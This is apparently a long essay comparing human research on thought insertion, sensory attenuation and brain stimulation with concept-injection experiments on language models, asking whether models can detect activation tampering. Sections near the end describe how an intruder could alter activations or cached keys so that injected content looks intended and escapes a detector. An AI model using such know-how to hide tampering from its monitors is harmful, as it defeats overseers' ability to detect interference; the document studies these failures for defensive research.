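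People can also learn to expect the touch at a different moment. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* (Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson, 2019), 30 people tapped a sensor with the right index finger 500 times, and each time a device tapped the left one, either at once or 100 milliseconds later. After training without a delay, an immediate tap of 2 newtons felt about 0.14 newtons weaker than the same tap when the right hand was at rest, while a delayed tap felt no weaker. After training with the delay, the reduction in felt force was smaller for the immediate tap and larger for the delayed one. In a separate group of 15, the delayed tap already felt weaker after 50 repetitions.

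Tickling showed the same effect. Among 30 other people, training with a delay of 150 milliseconds reduced how often they chose the delayed touch as the more ticklish one, from 73% to 65%. These shifts are small, and Kilteni and colleagues could not establish that people trained on the delay felt a delayed tap as weaker than an outside one. But the shifts show that people adapt to a steady disturbance, as a detector that kept retraining would.

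Not every laboratory finds attenuation for touch. Some experiments found that a predicted touch feels stronger if the active hand touches nothing. Job and Kilteni (2023), in *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch*, tested this and again found that the touch feels weaker. *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation* (2025) used virtual reality and found that self-made sounds seemed weaker to people but self-made touch did not. These results are hard to interpret partly because people who act also know when the effect will come. Knowing when a stimulus is due makes it seem weaker even if somebody else causes it, and much of the older research did not control for this.

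### Words in the head

Inner speech, the silent words people say to themselves, is closer to thought than touch is. Whitford, Jack and colleagues (2017), in *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech*, asked 42 people to say "ba" or "bi" silently when a moving line crossed a mark on a screen. At that moment, they heard a recording of a man saying one of the two syllables. Electrodes on the scalp measured the N1, a wave of brain activity that follows a sound after about a tenth of a second and is larger for louder sounds.

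The N1 was smaller than when people only listened, but only if the silent and heard syllables matched. The effect therefore depended on what people said to themselves, not just on the act of saying something. Whitford and colleagues concluded that inner speech comes with its own efference copy, as speaking aloud does. The P2, a slightly later wave, was smallest when the syllables did not match, so a match does not dampen the whole response to a sound.

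Patel, a psychologist, offered another explanation: the instruction to say "ba" leads people to expect to hear it. Whitford, Godwin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression*, therefore showed 70 people a syllable and asked them to remember it, without asking them to say it silently. The N1 was much the same whether or not the syllable they then heard matched. This counts against Patel's explanation but doesn't rule it out, since reading a syllable may create a weaker expectation than preparing to say it. The comparison was also between separate groups of people in separate experiments.

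The original effect has held up so far. *Gamma and Theta/Alpha-Band Oscillations in the Electroencephalogram* (2025) reports a smaller N1 for matching syllables in 129 people. However, Whitford and colleagues note that the effects in their later work were somewhat smaller than in the first experiment. Much of this evidence comes from the same research group, so replication by others would strengthen it.

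Related evidence from patients concerns speech aloud. *Neural responses to feedback information produced by self-generated or other-generated decision-making* (Toyomaki, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2017) summarises experiments in which Ford and colleagues recorded people talking and then played the recordings back to them. The N1 was smaller during talking than during playback in healthy people, but not in people with schizophrenia.

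Whitford's participants heard a stranger's recorded voice through headphones and had no reason to mistake it for their own, even when their brains responded to it less, as measured by a smaller N1. The prediction changed how the brain processed the sound, but participants could still tell where the sound came from. The smaller N1 therefore doesn't establish a theory of inserted thoughts in which a thought without a matching prediction feels like someone else's.

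### False feedback

In *Volition* (1963), the Danish psychologist Torsten Nielsen had people draw a straight line while watching their hand through an opening in a box. On some trials a mirror showed them the experimenter's hand instead, in the same kind of glove and in the same place. When the experimenter's hand drifted off the line, people generally took it for their own and steered their real hand the other way, which made their own line crooked. The experiment produced false ownership in healthy people using only feedback that looked right at the start.

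In *Limited conscious monitoring of motor performance in normal subjects* (1998), Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod had people trace a line straight ahead on a tablet. The participants could not see their hand, only the line it drew, which a computer secretly tilted by up to 10 degrees to the left or right. They succeeded in making the line look straight by moving their hand at an angle in the opposite direction, but when asked which way the hand had gone, they reported much less deviation than there had been. Andrea Slachevsky and colleagues later increased the tilt step by step, and healthy people became aware of a problem only at about 14 degrees on average.

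These participants corrected for an error they could not report, so asking a system about a disturbance can fail to reveal that it has registered one, as the theory allows. Conversely, someone who looked only at the corrections might conclude that the participants knew about the trick, when they had only a working control loop.

In these experiments, vision could override people's sense of where their hand was, and people had little reason to suspect a trick, so a warning might have changed what they reported. Still, the results fit poorly with the idea that any mismatch makes a movement feel foreign. People tolerated quite large mismatches, much as people in the experiment by Schreiner and colleagues tolerated a false report about whether their hand had hit its target.

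Louzolo, Kalckert and Petrovic (2015) explain in *When Passive Feels Active* that people with schizophrenia who see altered versions of their own movements are more likely than other people to accept them as their own, even when the delay or the change in direction is large. This is the opposite of what the simple comparator theory implies. If patients predict badly, their own movements should produce large errors, and they should disown too many of them.

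Louzolo and colleagues tested 71 healthy people, who filled in a questionnaire about delusion-like experiences. A stick connected each participant's hidden index finger to the finger of a visible model hand. Sometimes the participant moved the finger, and sometimes the experimenter did. The model finger moved either in time with the real one or half a second late. People with higher questionnaire scores felt more strongly that the model hand was theirs and that they controlled it, but only when the experimenter moved the finger.

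The correlation was modest, at 0.31 for the two feelings combined. It was 0.23 for the feeling of control alone, although this differed significantly from the correlation for active movements. Louzolo and colleagues suggest that people prone to delusions make weaker predictions and rely more on what they see.

The cue-weighting formula leads to a similar conclusion, and weak predictions would explain both why patients show less attenuation when they press on their own finger and why they accept a movement that isn't quite theirs. This explanation may be too simple, because patients give too little weight to their expectations in some experiments and too much in others, as Humpston, Adams and colleagues (2019) point out in *From Computation to the First-Person*. They suggest that the difference could depend on which level of the brain a task involves, or that patients have trouble adjusting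 the weights at all.

### Electrical stimulation of the brain

Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, operated on patients with epilepsy under local anaesthetic and touched the surface of the brain with an electrode to find out what each area did. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he recalled that when he made patients' hands move by stimulating the motor cortex, they said, "I didn't do that. You did." When he made a patient utter a sound, the patient told him, "You pulled it out of me."

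The comparator theory predicts this if the current enters after the point where the brain copies the command. But these patients also knew that a surgeon had an electrode on their brain, and could work out from that alone who had moved the hand. Penfield was also looking back over a long career, and he didn't say how many patients he had asked.

*Functional organization of human supplementary motor cortex studied by electrical stimulation* (Itzhak Fried and colleagues, 1991) reports on 13 patients who had electrodes on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, in an area that helps to prepare movements. Stimulation at some sites gave patients an "urge" to move part of the body, or a sense that it was about to move. In some cases a stronger current at the same site then produced a movement. The current could therefore produce something like the preparation for an act without the act. It is harder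 to say whether the patients felt that the urge was their own, because people also speak of an urge to sneeze without thinking of it as a decision.

*Electric current stimulates laughter* (1998), a later paper from Fried's group, describes a more telling case. A 16-year-old girl laughed whenever the researchers stimulated a small area of her left frontal lobe. When they asked her why, she attributed the laughter to whatever was in front of her, such as a picture of a horse. Once it was the doctors: "You guys are just so funny… standing around." Her laughter had a foreign cause inside her brain, but she explained it with a reason that any observer who didn't know about the electrode would have accepted.

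Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009), in *Movement intention after parietal cortex stimulation in humans*, stimulated the brains of seven patients during surgery for tumours. In three patients, they stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. These patients felt a wish to move an arm, a foot or their lips, and without prompting described it in words such as "desire" and "wanting to". With a stronger current, they believed that they had moved. One said, "I moved my mouth, I talked, what did I say?" The patient had not spoken, and muscle recordings showed no activity. In the other four, the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward. These patients' mouths or limbs moved, sometimes in large movements across several joints, but they denied having moved.

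Both results are hard to explain with a rule that assigns authorship by prediction error alone. If the parietal current created a prediction of movement, the lack of any movement should have produced a large error, yet the patients believed they had moved. The premotor current produced a movement that the patients had not intended. It should have felt imposed, as it did to Penfield's patients, but these patients did not notice it. Desmurget and colleagues argue that people are mainly aware of the movement they predict, and much less aware of the one they make. That fits the earlier suggestion by Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith that people have access to their predictions but not to the details of their motor commands.

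The comparator model could still be right if the current disabled part of the comparator, since electrical stimulation can disrupt a brain area as well as activate it. Data from seven patients with brain tumours cannot settle whether this happened. Knowing that they were having brain surgery does not alone explain why Penfield's patients disowned real movements while Desmurget's claimed movements that never happened, because both groups knew. The site of stimulation seems to have mattered a great deal. By analogy, a vector that acts early in a model's computation, on whatever serves as its intention, might lead the model to treat the result as its own and give reasons for it.

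## Clinical reports of thought insertion and the ways attribution fails

Fried's patient gave her own reasons for laughter that an electrode had caused. By contrast, people who experience thought insertion believe that someone else has put thoughts into their minds that, as far as anyone can tell, their own brains produced. Psychiatrists see this delusion most often in schizophrenia, but it also occurs in other psychotic illnesses and in mood disorders.

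### What patients report

The psychiatrist C. S. Mellor published the best-known report of thought insertion in 1970. The patient described looking out of a window and thinking that the garden looked nice when the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews, a television presenter, came into their mind. "He treats my mind like a screen," the patient said. Frith quoted another patient, who had thoughts such as "Kill God" and explained, "They come from this chap, Chris. They are his thoughts." Langland-Hassan (2008) points out in *Fractured Phenomenologies* that both patients place the thoughts in "my mind". They experience the thoughts from the inside, not as if overhearing somebody, and deny only that the thoughts are theirs.

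Many philosophers describe thought insertion as a sense of ownership without a sense of agency. Gallagher and Trigg (2016), in *Agency and Anxiety*, illustrate the difference with a person pushed from behind, who knows that she is the one moving but that she didn't start the movement. This description only partly fits thought insertion, because patients also say that the thought belongs to someone else.

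Only some thoughts are affected. Mellor's patient had no doubt that the thoughts admiring the garden were their own. Strange content does not distinguish the affected thoughts from the rest. *Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance* (Sterzer, Mishara and colleagues, 2016) reports an interview with a man who had the thought of buying bananas and believed that someone else, in a supermarket, was thinking it. He was disturbed by "the constant interruption of my thinking". A woman quoted in *I Me Mine* said that her own thoughts might say the same thing as the inserted ones, but that the feeling was different.

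Patients also differ in whom they blame and how they think the thoughts were inserted. Some name a person they know or a celebrity, others mention electricity, hypnosis or the television, and some name nobody. *Dream Insertion* (Clayton and Grover, 2026) describes a 34-year-old man who believed that an outside agent was inserting his dreams.

Estimates of how common thought insertion is vary considerably. Mellor found it in about a fifth of patients with schizophrenia. Victor Peralta and Manuel Cuesta found almost the same figure in 1999, and about 7% in psychotic patients with mood disorders. Sterzer and colleagues, citing an international study from the 1970s, put it at about half of patients with schizophrenia. Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap, since 36% of Peralta and Cuesta's patients with schizophrenia had the broader complaint that someone was influencing their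 thoughts.

### Voices, outside control and unwanted thoughts

People who hear voices usually experience speech, whereas inserted thoughts are typically silent. The border between the two symptoms is unclear, though. In 1985 John Junginger and Cynthia Frame asked 26 patients to rate the location of their voices on a scale from 1 (clearly inside the head) to 10 (clearly outside it), and 11 gave a rating of 5 or less. In a 1996 survey of 100 patients who heard voices, Tony Nayani and Anthony David found that 46 also reported inserted thoughts. Humpston and colleagues argue that the two symptoms can't always be separated and may come from similar processes in the brain.

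Delusions of control concern movement. Gallagher and Trigg quote a patient who believed that a computer in his brain turned him left and right, "as if I were being steered around". He had no doubt that he was the one turning. Psychiatrists also recognise a similar delusion about thinking, called influenced or "made" thinking, in which a person accepts a thought as his own but believes that someone made him think it. The philosophers G. Lynn Stephens and George Graham distinguish this from thought insertion, in which the patient believes that the other agent also did the thinking.

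A similar distinction applies to language models, although these writers don't discuss them. Using a steering vector resembles influenced thinking because the vector pushes the model's own computation towards a word, while a prefill is closer to an inserted thought because it supplies the finished word.

People regard unwanted thoughts, unlike inserted ones, as their own. Examples are a tune stuck in the head and the distressing thoughts that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can't stop. Langland-Hassan's *Thought Insertion as a Persecutory Delusion* quotes a member of an online forum who had both intrusive and inserted thoughts. The only difference this person could name was that the inserted ones seemed foreign and came from an outside source.

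### Extending the comparator to thought

In 1978, Feinberg applied the idea of efference copy to schizophrenia, covering thoughts as well as movements. He later explained in Psychiatric Times that he had assumed the control systems for movement also operate in thinking, which the nineteenth-century neurologist John Hughlings Jackson had called our most complex motor act. If so, each thought would come with a copy of the command that produced it, and a faulty copy would not match the thought. In his 1992 version, Frith proposed that patients lose track of their intention to think something, so the thought comes unexpectedly and seems to be someone else's.

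In *The neural basis of hallucinations and delusions* (2005), Frith still attributed thought insertion to a faulty forward model. By 2012 he had conceded that this approach gave no plausible account of thought insertion, and noted the irony that he had first proposed the comparator theory to explain it.

In *The comparator account on thought insertion, alien voices and inner speech*, Vicente argues that one difficulty in applying the comparator model to thoughts is identifying what the brain would compare. When a man reaches for a cup, his brain sends a command to his muscles and predicts how the movement will feel. Thoughts have no obvious equivalent of either. If a woman's brain predicts that she will think the garden looks nice, the prediction already seems to be that thought. People also don't normally intend a thought before they have it. If they did, the intention would itself be a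 thought and would need an earlier intention, and so on without end.

Gallagher has also argued that people have no use for such a check, because nobody can put a thought directly into another person's head the way they can move another person's arm. A mechanism for detecting inserted thoughts would therefore have given no evolutionary advantage.

This last objection has little force for a language model, because anyone with write access to the activations can do what Gallagher says nobody can do to a person. The problem of what to compare is also smaller in the loop through the text, because a predicted 3% chance of "bread" differs from the word "bread" itself. That problem is larger across a stretch of layers, where perfectly predicting the state at layer 40 would amount to computing layer 40.

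Unbidden thoughts are a problem for comparator accounts of agency in both people and models. People can't predict when an old song will come to mind, but they don't conclude that someone else is thinking it. If a failed prediction were enough to make a thought feel foreign, people would disown thoughts all day. A model that disowned every improbable token would likewise keep disowning its own output, since random sampling regularly picks such tokens.

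Even if a mismatch could show that a thought was unexpected, it wouldn't show that the thought came from a particular person, such as Eamonn Andrews. Carruthers, who defends the comparator model for movement, discusses a different fault in *Delusions of Thought Insertion and the Sense of Agency*, a blog post signed DrNPC. Patients with thought insertion and related symptoms are worse than other people at suppressing an obvious word, such as "oven" after "The dough was put in the hot…". That could explain why unwanted thoughts get through, but Carruthers says he doesn't know why patients attribute them to someone else.

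### Thought as inner speech

One reply is that these "thoughts" are silent speech. Speaking is a movement, and if people use the same machinery for inner speech, it has a motor command that the brain could copy. Langland-Hassan argued in 2008 that the brain normally uses its predictions to filter inner speech, and that thought insertion and voices both occur when the filter fails. On his account, the patient reports a voice if the unfiltered speech is vivid and seems to come from outside, and an inserted thought if it is faint and seems to come from inside.

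Swiney and Sousa (2014), in *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations*, accept that inner speech involves the motor system but reject the idea of a filter, in which the brain predicts inner speech and then weakens it. They propose that inner speech is the prediction itself, which people experience as silent words. A fault in prediction would then change how the words seem and create a mismatch with what the person intended to say. Whitford's finding that silent syllables reduce the brain's response to matching sounds fits both accounts, since the brain predicts the sound in each.

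There is little evidence on whether inserted thoughts are inner speech. Langland-Hassan later noted that clinicians don't routinely ask patients whether their inserted thoughts are in English or any other language. He suggested finding out whether inserted thoughts stop after a stroke that damages language areas, but knew of no such reports. Some of Nayani and David's patients described inserted thoughts as impulses or visual images, which are not inner speech. Walsh and colleagues (2015) used hypnosis to give healthy people the experience of thought insertion and found reduced activity in language and movement networks. They did not find the overactivity expected if the brain had failed to dampen its own signals, though hypnotised volunteers may differ from patients.

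### Beliefs about an odd thought

Stephens and Graham argue that people disown a thought when it doesn't fit their idea of what they believe and want. If the thought also seems intelligent, they infer that another mind produced it. This directly addresses why patients attribute the thought to another agent, but Langland-Hassan has a good objection. The belief that a television presenter is using one's mind fits badly with almost everything a person believed before the illness, so on this account patients should disown that belief first, and they don't. The thought about bananas is also hard to explain this way. Gallagher and Trigg ask why someone who noticed an inconsistency wouldn't just conclude that he had been inconsistent.

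Two-factor accounts explain delusions as a strange experience combined with a fault in reasoning. Their standard example is the Capgras delusion, in which people believe that an impostor has replaced a relative. The relative's face no longer produces the usual emotional response, which suggests an impostor, and a fault in reasoning stops the patient from rejecting that idea. In thought insertion, a comparator error could provide the strange experience.

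Langland-Hassan once defended an account of this kind but now doubts it. If the fault in reasoning affected every topic, patients should develop delusions about all sorts of odd experiences. If it affected only beliefs about who controls their thoughts, it would explain the delusion without any strange experience. He proposes instead that thought insertion is a persecutory delusion (a belief that others intend harm) and that inserted thoughts needn't share any special feeling. He cites a study that followed 411 patients for five years and found that the themes of their delusions were as likely to change as to stay the same.

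The distressing forum posts he quotes support this, although, as he says, nobody can confirm that they are sincere. The man who thought about bananas fits less well, since he complained of interruption, not harm. Diagnostic tools don't settle the question either, since one standard tool defines thought insertion as an experience and another as a belief. In *Delusional Beliefs and Thought Insertion*, Humpston and Broome consider the possibility that it is a nearly sensory experience to which patients often add a delusional explanation. If thought insertion is only a belief, it can tell us little about comparators.

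### Thoughts that context fails to predict

Sterzer and colleagues drop the comparison between thoughts and actions but keep the role of prediction. A person's previous thoughts, surroundings and interests normally make her next thought somewhat predictable, even if she isn't aware of this. Someone who sees a photograph of Ada isn't surprised to think of her. This account doesn't require an intention to think, so it avoids the regress. If the context predicts thoughts only weakly, a thought seems to come from nowhere and catches the patient's attention, and she looks for an explanation. Another person is a natural explanation, since someone else's remark can interrupt a train of thought in much the same way.

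The Heidelberg psychiatrist Willy Mayer-Gross took mescaline in the 1920s to understand psychosis better. He concluded that patients' thoughts take on a sensory quality, and that patients perceive them as alien rather than inferring that they come from an outside source. *Voices and Thoughts in Psychosis* describes the philosopher Johannes Roessler's related view that thought insertion occurs when a thought no longer makes sense as part of the ongoing process of thinking.

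In this theory, an error has more effect when the prediction is less reliable relative to the incoming signal. The same is true in the cue-weighting formula, where a 3 cm discrepancy shifted the estimate of the woman with the raised hand by 2.4 cm instead of 0.6 cm when her forward model was less reliable. By analogy, weak predictions could give an ordinary thought an unusually large effect.

A comparator that divides each error by its usual size would do the opposite. With the less reliable forward model, discrepancies of 3 cm become fairly common, so this one falls from about 2.7σ to 1.3σ. Poor prediction therefore causes false alarms only if the system still measures its errors against an older, stricter standard. This might happen early in an illness, and could certainly happen to a detector calibrated on one kind of text and used on another.

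Sterzer and colleagues support their theory with evidence that context affects people with schizophrenia less than it affects others. For example, a patch surrounded by a high-contrast background looks fainter to most people than it is, but many patients judge it more accurately. The researchers acknowledge that they know of no such vision study that examined thought insertion specifically.

In *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action*, Lukitsch (2025) defends a single theory of agency for thought and movement. In his model, the command and the prediction are the same thing. A person begins with a vague sense of where a thought is going, and this sharpens until it becomes the thought, so there is no second thought to compare it with. The sense of agency comes from reducing errors over time. A song that comes to mind unbidden causes an error that the brain soon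 reduces, while an inserted thought causes one that persists. Lukitsch suggests that only some thoughts are affected because the brain gives too much weight to particular errors while the rest of the system remains intact.

His argument shows at most that such a theory is possible, as he says himself. The theory also poses a problem for security, because if one representation serves as both command and prediction, an intruder who alters it alters both at once, and no mismatch appears.

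### False alarms and borrowed ideas

For security, the most important fact about thought insertion is that the patient's report of an intruder is a false alarm. A real intruder benefits from the opposite error, in which the target attributes foreign content to itself. Studying patients can therefore suggest why a detector might report tampering that didn't happen, but it is much less useful for understanding how a detector might miss a real attack. The two errors are connected, because operators who receive too many false alarms may raise the threshold or stop paying attention.

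Healthy people can also mistake their own thoughts for someone else's. In 2013 Swiney and Sousa told volunteers that a machine could transfer thoughts from another person, and asked them to click a mouse whenever a target thought seemed not to be their own. The machine transferred nothing, but within five minutes 72% had attributed at least one thought to the other person. The instructions made an outside source seem plausible. Asking a language model whether someone has injected a concept could have a similar effect, which is one reason to ask the same question in conversations where nothing has been injected.

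The opposite error is better known from research on memory. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that memories carry no label of their source, and that people infer the source from the qualities of the memory. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail and more about time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them. Psychologists call this inference source monitoring, and it doesn't need a forward model because the judgement comes afterwards.

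Johnson, Raye and colleagues also found that when people wrongly recognised a word nobody had said, they tended to credit it to the other person in the experiment, apparently because they expected to remember making up a word themselves. This bias may partly explain why patients credit another agent with a thought that seems to have taken no effort, although the experiment tested memory in healthy people.

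In cryptomnesia, people mistake someone else's idea for their own. A US judge ruled in 1976 that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the tune of "He's So Fine" in his song "My Sweet Lord". Alan Brown and Dana Murphy produced the effect in the laboratory in 1989. People in groups of four took turns naming members of a category, then each tried to recall their own answers and, after that, to think of new ones. In both tasks, people repeated other participants' answers despite instructions not to. They most often repeated answers from the person who had spoken just before them, perhaps because they had been busy preparing their own.

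Cryptomnesia is a closer human parallel to a successful attack than thought insertion is. The foreign idea leaves a memory that doesn't show the idea's source, just as the total in the residual stream doesn't show which terms produced it.

### Six ways attribution can fail

The table below lists six kinds of failure. The human examples come from the research described so far, while the model examples are inferences about how the same failure would look in a machine.

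| Failure | What happens | Human example | In a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alarm | Foreign content passes unnoticed | People don't notice that a computer has tilted the line they are drawing | Someone adds a bread vector, and the model says that nothing unusual has happened |
| False alarm | The system judges its own content foreign | Thought insertion | The model reports an injection in a clean conversation |
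| False ownership | The system claims foreign content as its own, often with an invented reason | Cryptomnesia; laughter that an electrode causes and the patient attributes to a picture | The model explains why it chose a word that a developer prefilled |
| Wrong source | The system notices something odd but blames the wrong cause | Thought insertion, if a real disturbance in the brain lies behind it | The model notices the effect of a vector but blames the user's wording |
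| Alarm without correction | The system notices tampering that still changes its behaviour | Penfield's patients knew that he had moved their hands, but their hands moved anyway | The model reports a bread vector and goes on writing about bread |
| Corrupted reference | The tampering also alters what the comparator checks against | A planted hint leads people to claim a movement they never made | An intruder changes the cached keys and values so that an inserted word looks intended |

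Thought insertion appears twice because its explanations disagree. If Sterzer and colleagues are right, the patient notices something unusual happening in their brain but attributes it to the wrong cause. On Langland-Hassan's later view, the thought itself may be ordinary and the report a false alarm. Similarly, when a model reports an injection in a conversation where nothing was injected, its activations may have been unusual for some other reason, or it may only have given a plausible answer to a leading question.

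A model may fail to notice a prefilled word without claiming that it meant to write it. That claim, false ownership, is a further error, so researchers need to ask about both. Some clinical evidence for false ownership comes from an experiment by Elena Daprati and colleagues, which Gallagher and Trigg describe. People moved a hand while watching either their own hand or someone else's on a screen, and they mistook the other person's hand for their own in about 30% of cases. Among patients with schizophrenia who had a history of delusions of control or hallucinations, the figure was 50–77%. However, all of them were moving their own hands at the time, so they may have been judging whether the hand on screen matched their movement, rather than who had moved it.

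Three of the failures have no good clinical counterpart. Missed alarms and alarm without correction both require real foreign content, and nobody puts content directly into patients' brains outside the laboratory or operating theatre. The patient who felt that a computer was steering him came close to alarm without correction, but the computer didn't exist. A corrupted reference is the least likely of the three to occur through illness, because a disease would have to disturb both a thought and the brain's prediction of it in matching ways.

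## Experiments that inject activations and ask the model

In concept injection, researchers add a vector for a known concept to a language model's residual stream and ask the model whether it notices anything. They know which trials included a vector and what concept it stood for, so they can mark each answer right or wrong. Clinicians can't check a patient's report of an inserted thought this way, because nobody knows what, if anything, disturbed the patient's thinking. Lindsey designed the concept injection test for Anthropic's Claude models, and most later researchers have adapted it.

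### How a trial works

To compute the vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave the model a request such as "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at the last token before the reply. Lindsey then subtracted the model's average activations when other words replaced "bread" in the request, which left roughly what is specific to bread. The main experiments used 50 randomly chosen words.

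In the test, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. In the next message, the researcher asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. On injection trials, the software scales the vector by a strength multiplier and adds it at one layer, from just before this message through the end of the reply.

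Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply passed only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a vector for "love" makes the word "love" more likely. A model asked what it is thinking about might begin "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer, and then add "love" because of the vector. The report would be true even though the model had not registered anything unusual. A "yes" at the start of the reply is harder to explain this way, since a vector for love has no obvious connection with being tampered with.

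### What Claude Opus 4.1 reported

Claude Opus 4.1's success rate peaked at 20% when Lindsey added the vector about two-thirds of the way up the layers, at a strength of 2 or 4. Neither Opus 4.1 nor the other production Claude models had false alarms on clean trials. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

Lindsey tested two more mundane explanations. The vectors might simply make the model more likely to say yes, so Lindsey also injected them during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. It didn't say yes any more often. (This may not hold for small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) attributes the whole increase in "yes" to a general shift towards that answer.) Alternatively, the vector might make the model inclined to talk about bread, which it could do by claiming to detect a thought about it.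 So Lindsey told the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still passed on 18% of 50 trials.

Random vectors had much less effect. Opus 4.1 noticed them only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in 9 of 100 trials, so it wasn't simply responding to the size of the disturbance. At strength 4, it noticed concept vectors with their signs reversed about as well as the originals, but the words it claimed to notice, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern.

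The results depended on the explanation at the start of the prompt. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes on 20% of clean trials and 42% of injection trials. Only 2 of the 50 injection replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found that two open-weight models made fewer detections and raised more false alarms without the explanation. This is a serious limitation for a tamper alarm, because a real intruder won't warn the model to look for an injection.

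In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models performed well above chance on both tasks, so they weren't simply mistaking the injected concept for part of the text.

### The failures

Even under the best conditions, about 80% of trials failed. Lindsey describes several kinds of failure, but matching them to the six ways attribution can fail is an inference.

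The most common error was failing to report an injection, especially at low strengths. Sometimes the model missed the injection even though the concept clearly affected its reply. After an injection of "ocean", the model said that it didn't detect a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

At high injection strengths, the concept dominated the reply. With "dust", the model described a faint speck of dust as if the speck were in front of it, which resembles attributing the concept to the wrong source. With "vegetables", it said that fruits and vegetables "are good for me", which looks like false ownership. But Lindsey calls such replies "brain damage", and the vector may have overwhelmed the output without the model attributing the concept to any source.

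False alarms were rare in production models but sometimes frequent in versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests. When one of these versions reported thoughts that nobody had injected, it most often named "apple" or "elephant". Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that "apple" was also the most common wrong guess when open-weight models correctly detected an injection. Detecting an injection but misidentifying its content doesn't fit any of the six failures. Such an alarm would still give an operator good reason to investigate.

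Sometimes the model detected the injection late. When "amphitheaters" was injected at a later layer, the model denied detecting anything, said its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and then noticed the odd word and changed its answer. The word was improbable at that point, so the model could have detected the injection from the text alone. Detection from text only works once the tampering has reached the output.

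The test can't show alarm without correction, because it asks the model to talk about the concept. Lindsey produced something close to a corrupted reference in a separate experiment. Injecting a concept before a prefilled word made the model more likely to accept the word as its own.

### Carriers and gates

Macar and colleagues, who include Lindsey, looked for the mechanism by which Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers, detects injected concepts. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37. The model detected roughly 39% of the injections and gave no false alarms. The detection rate varied by concept, from 97% for "trees" to 0% for "monuments".

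The researchers used transcoders to see what happened in between. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates an MLP using a very large number of units called features. Most features are inactive at any moment, which makes it easier to work out what each one responds to.

Two groups of features stood out. One group, which the researchers call gates, pushes the model towards answering "No". Many gates are also active in ordinary text where someone is giving a negative answer. The most important gate, in layer 45, is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls as an injection gets stronger.

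The other group consists of hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the residual stream moves further in a particular direction. Some respond to subject matter, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and abrupt changes of topic in informal writing. The carriers suppress the gates, so the model no longer defaults to "No".

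Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the features directly. When they reset the main gates to their clean values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injected run into a clean one, the model falsely reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Switching off the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate. Features that push towards "Yes" made almost no difference, so the model seems to report an injection because something has switched off its usual denial.

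Naming the concept depends on largely different layers from detecting the injection. To test naming separately, the researchers prefilled the reply with a statement that the model had detected a thought and let the model supply the word. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection worked best for injections in the middle layers, while naming improved towards the later ones. This makes sense because a bread vector added near the output makes the word "bread" likely even if the model doesn't recognise the vector as foreign.

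Models learn to detect injections during the training that follows their initial training on text. Before this training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one, so its answers didn't indicate whether there had been an injection. Another model, OLMo, has public copies from each stage of training, so the researchers could see when detection improved. Training on example replies didn't improve it, but direct preference optimisation (DPO) did. DPO shows the model pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

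When the researchers repeated this stage themselves, OLMo's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points. When they shuffled the preferences, the difference fell to 0.6 points. Training data on any one of the subjects they tried was enough to produce the effect, and no particular subject was necessary. Macar and colleagues don't know why learning to prefer one ordinary reply to another should produce such a detector.

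The model can also detect more than it normally reports. Earlier research had found a direction in the residual stream that makes chat models refuse requests. Removing this direction from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, probably because training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. But removing it also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. At those rates, if someone tampered with one conversation in a thousand, as in the earlier example, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Macar and colleagues got a better result by training one extra vector and leaving it in place permanently. This raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without adding false alarms.

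### How far this resembles a comparator

The carriers in Gemma's circuit could be responding to activations that are far from their usual values. That would be e = y − μ, where μ is a fixed average, and the circuit would not need anything like the forward model f in the comparator's formula, e = y − f(x, u). This would be like the woman who raised her hand noticing a push only because her hand is rarely 18 cm above the table, whatever command she had sent.

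In one respect the circuit does behave like a comparator, because it can detect both a disturbance and its opposite. The error measure d² is the same for both, whereas a mechanism that measured activation along a single "yes" direction could respond to only one. Macar and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between the two concepts in each direction. The model detected both injections in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs made from concepts it detected badly. The main gate's activation also falls whichever way the vector points. So the circuit partly measures how far the state has moved, though for most pairs the direction still mattered.

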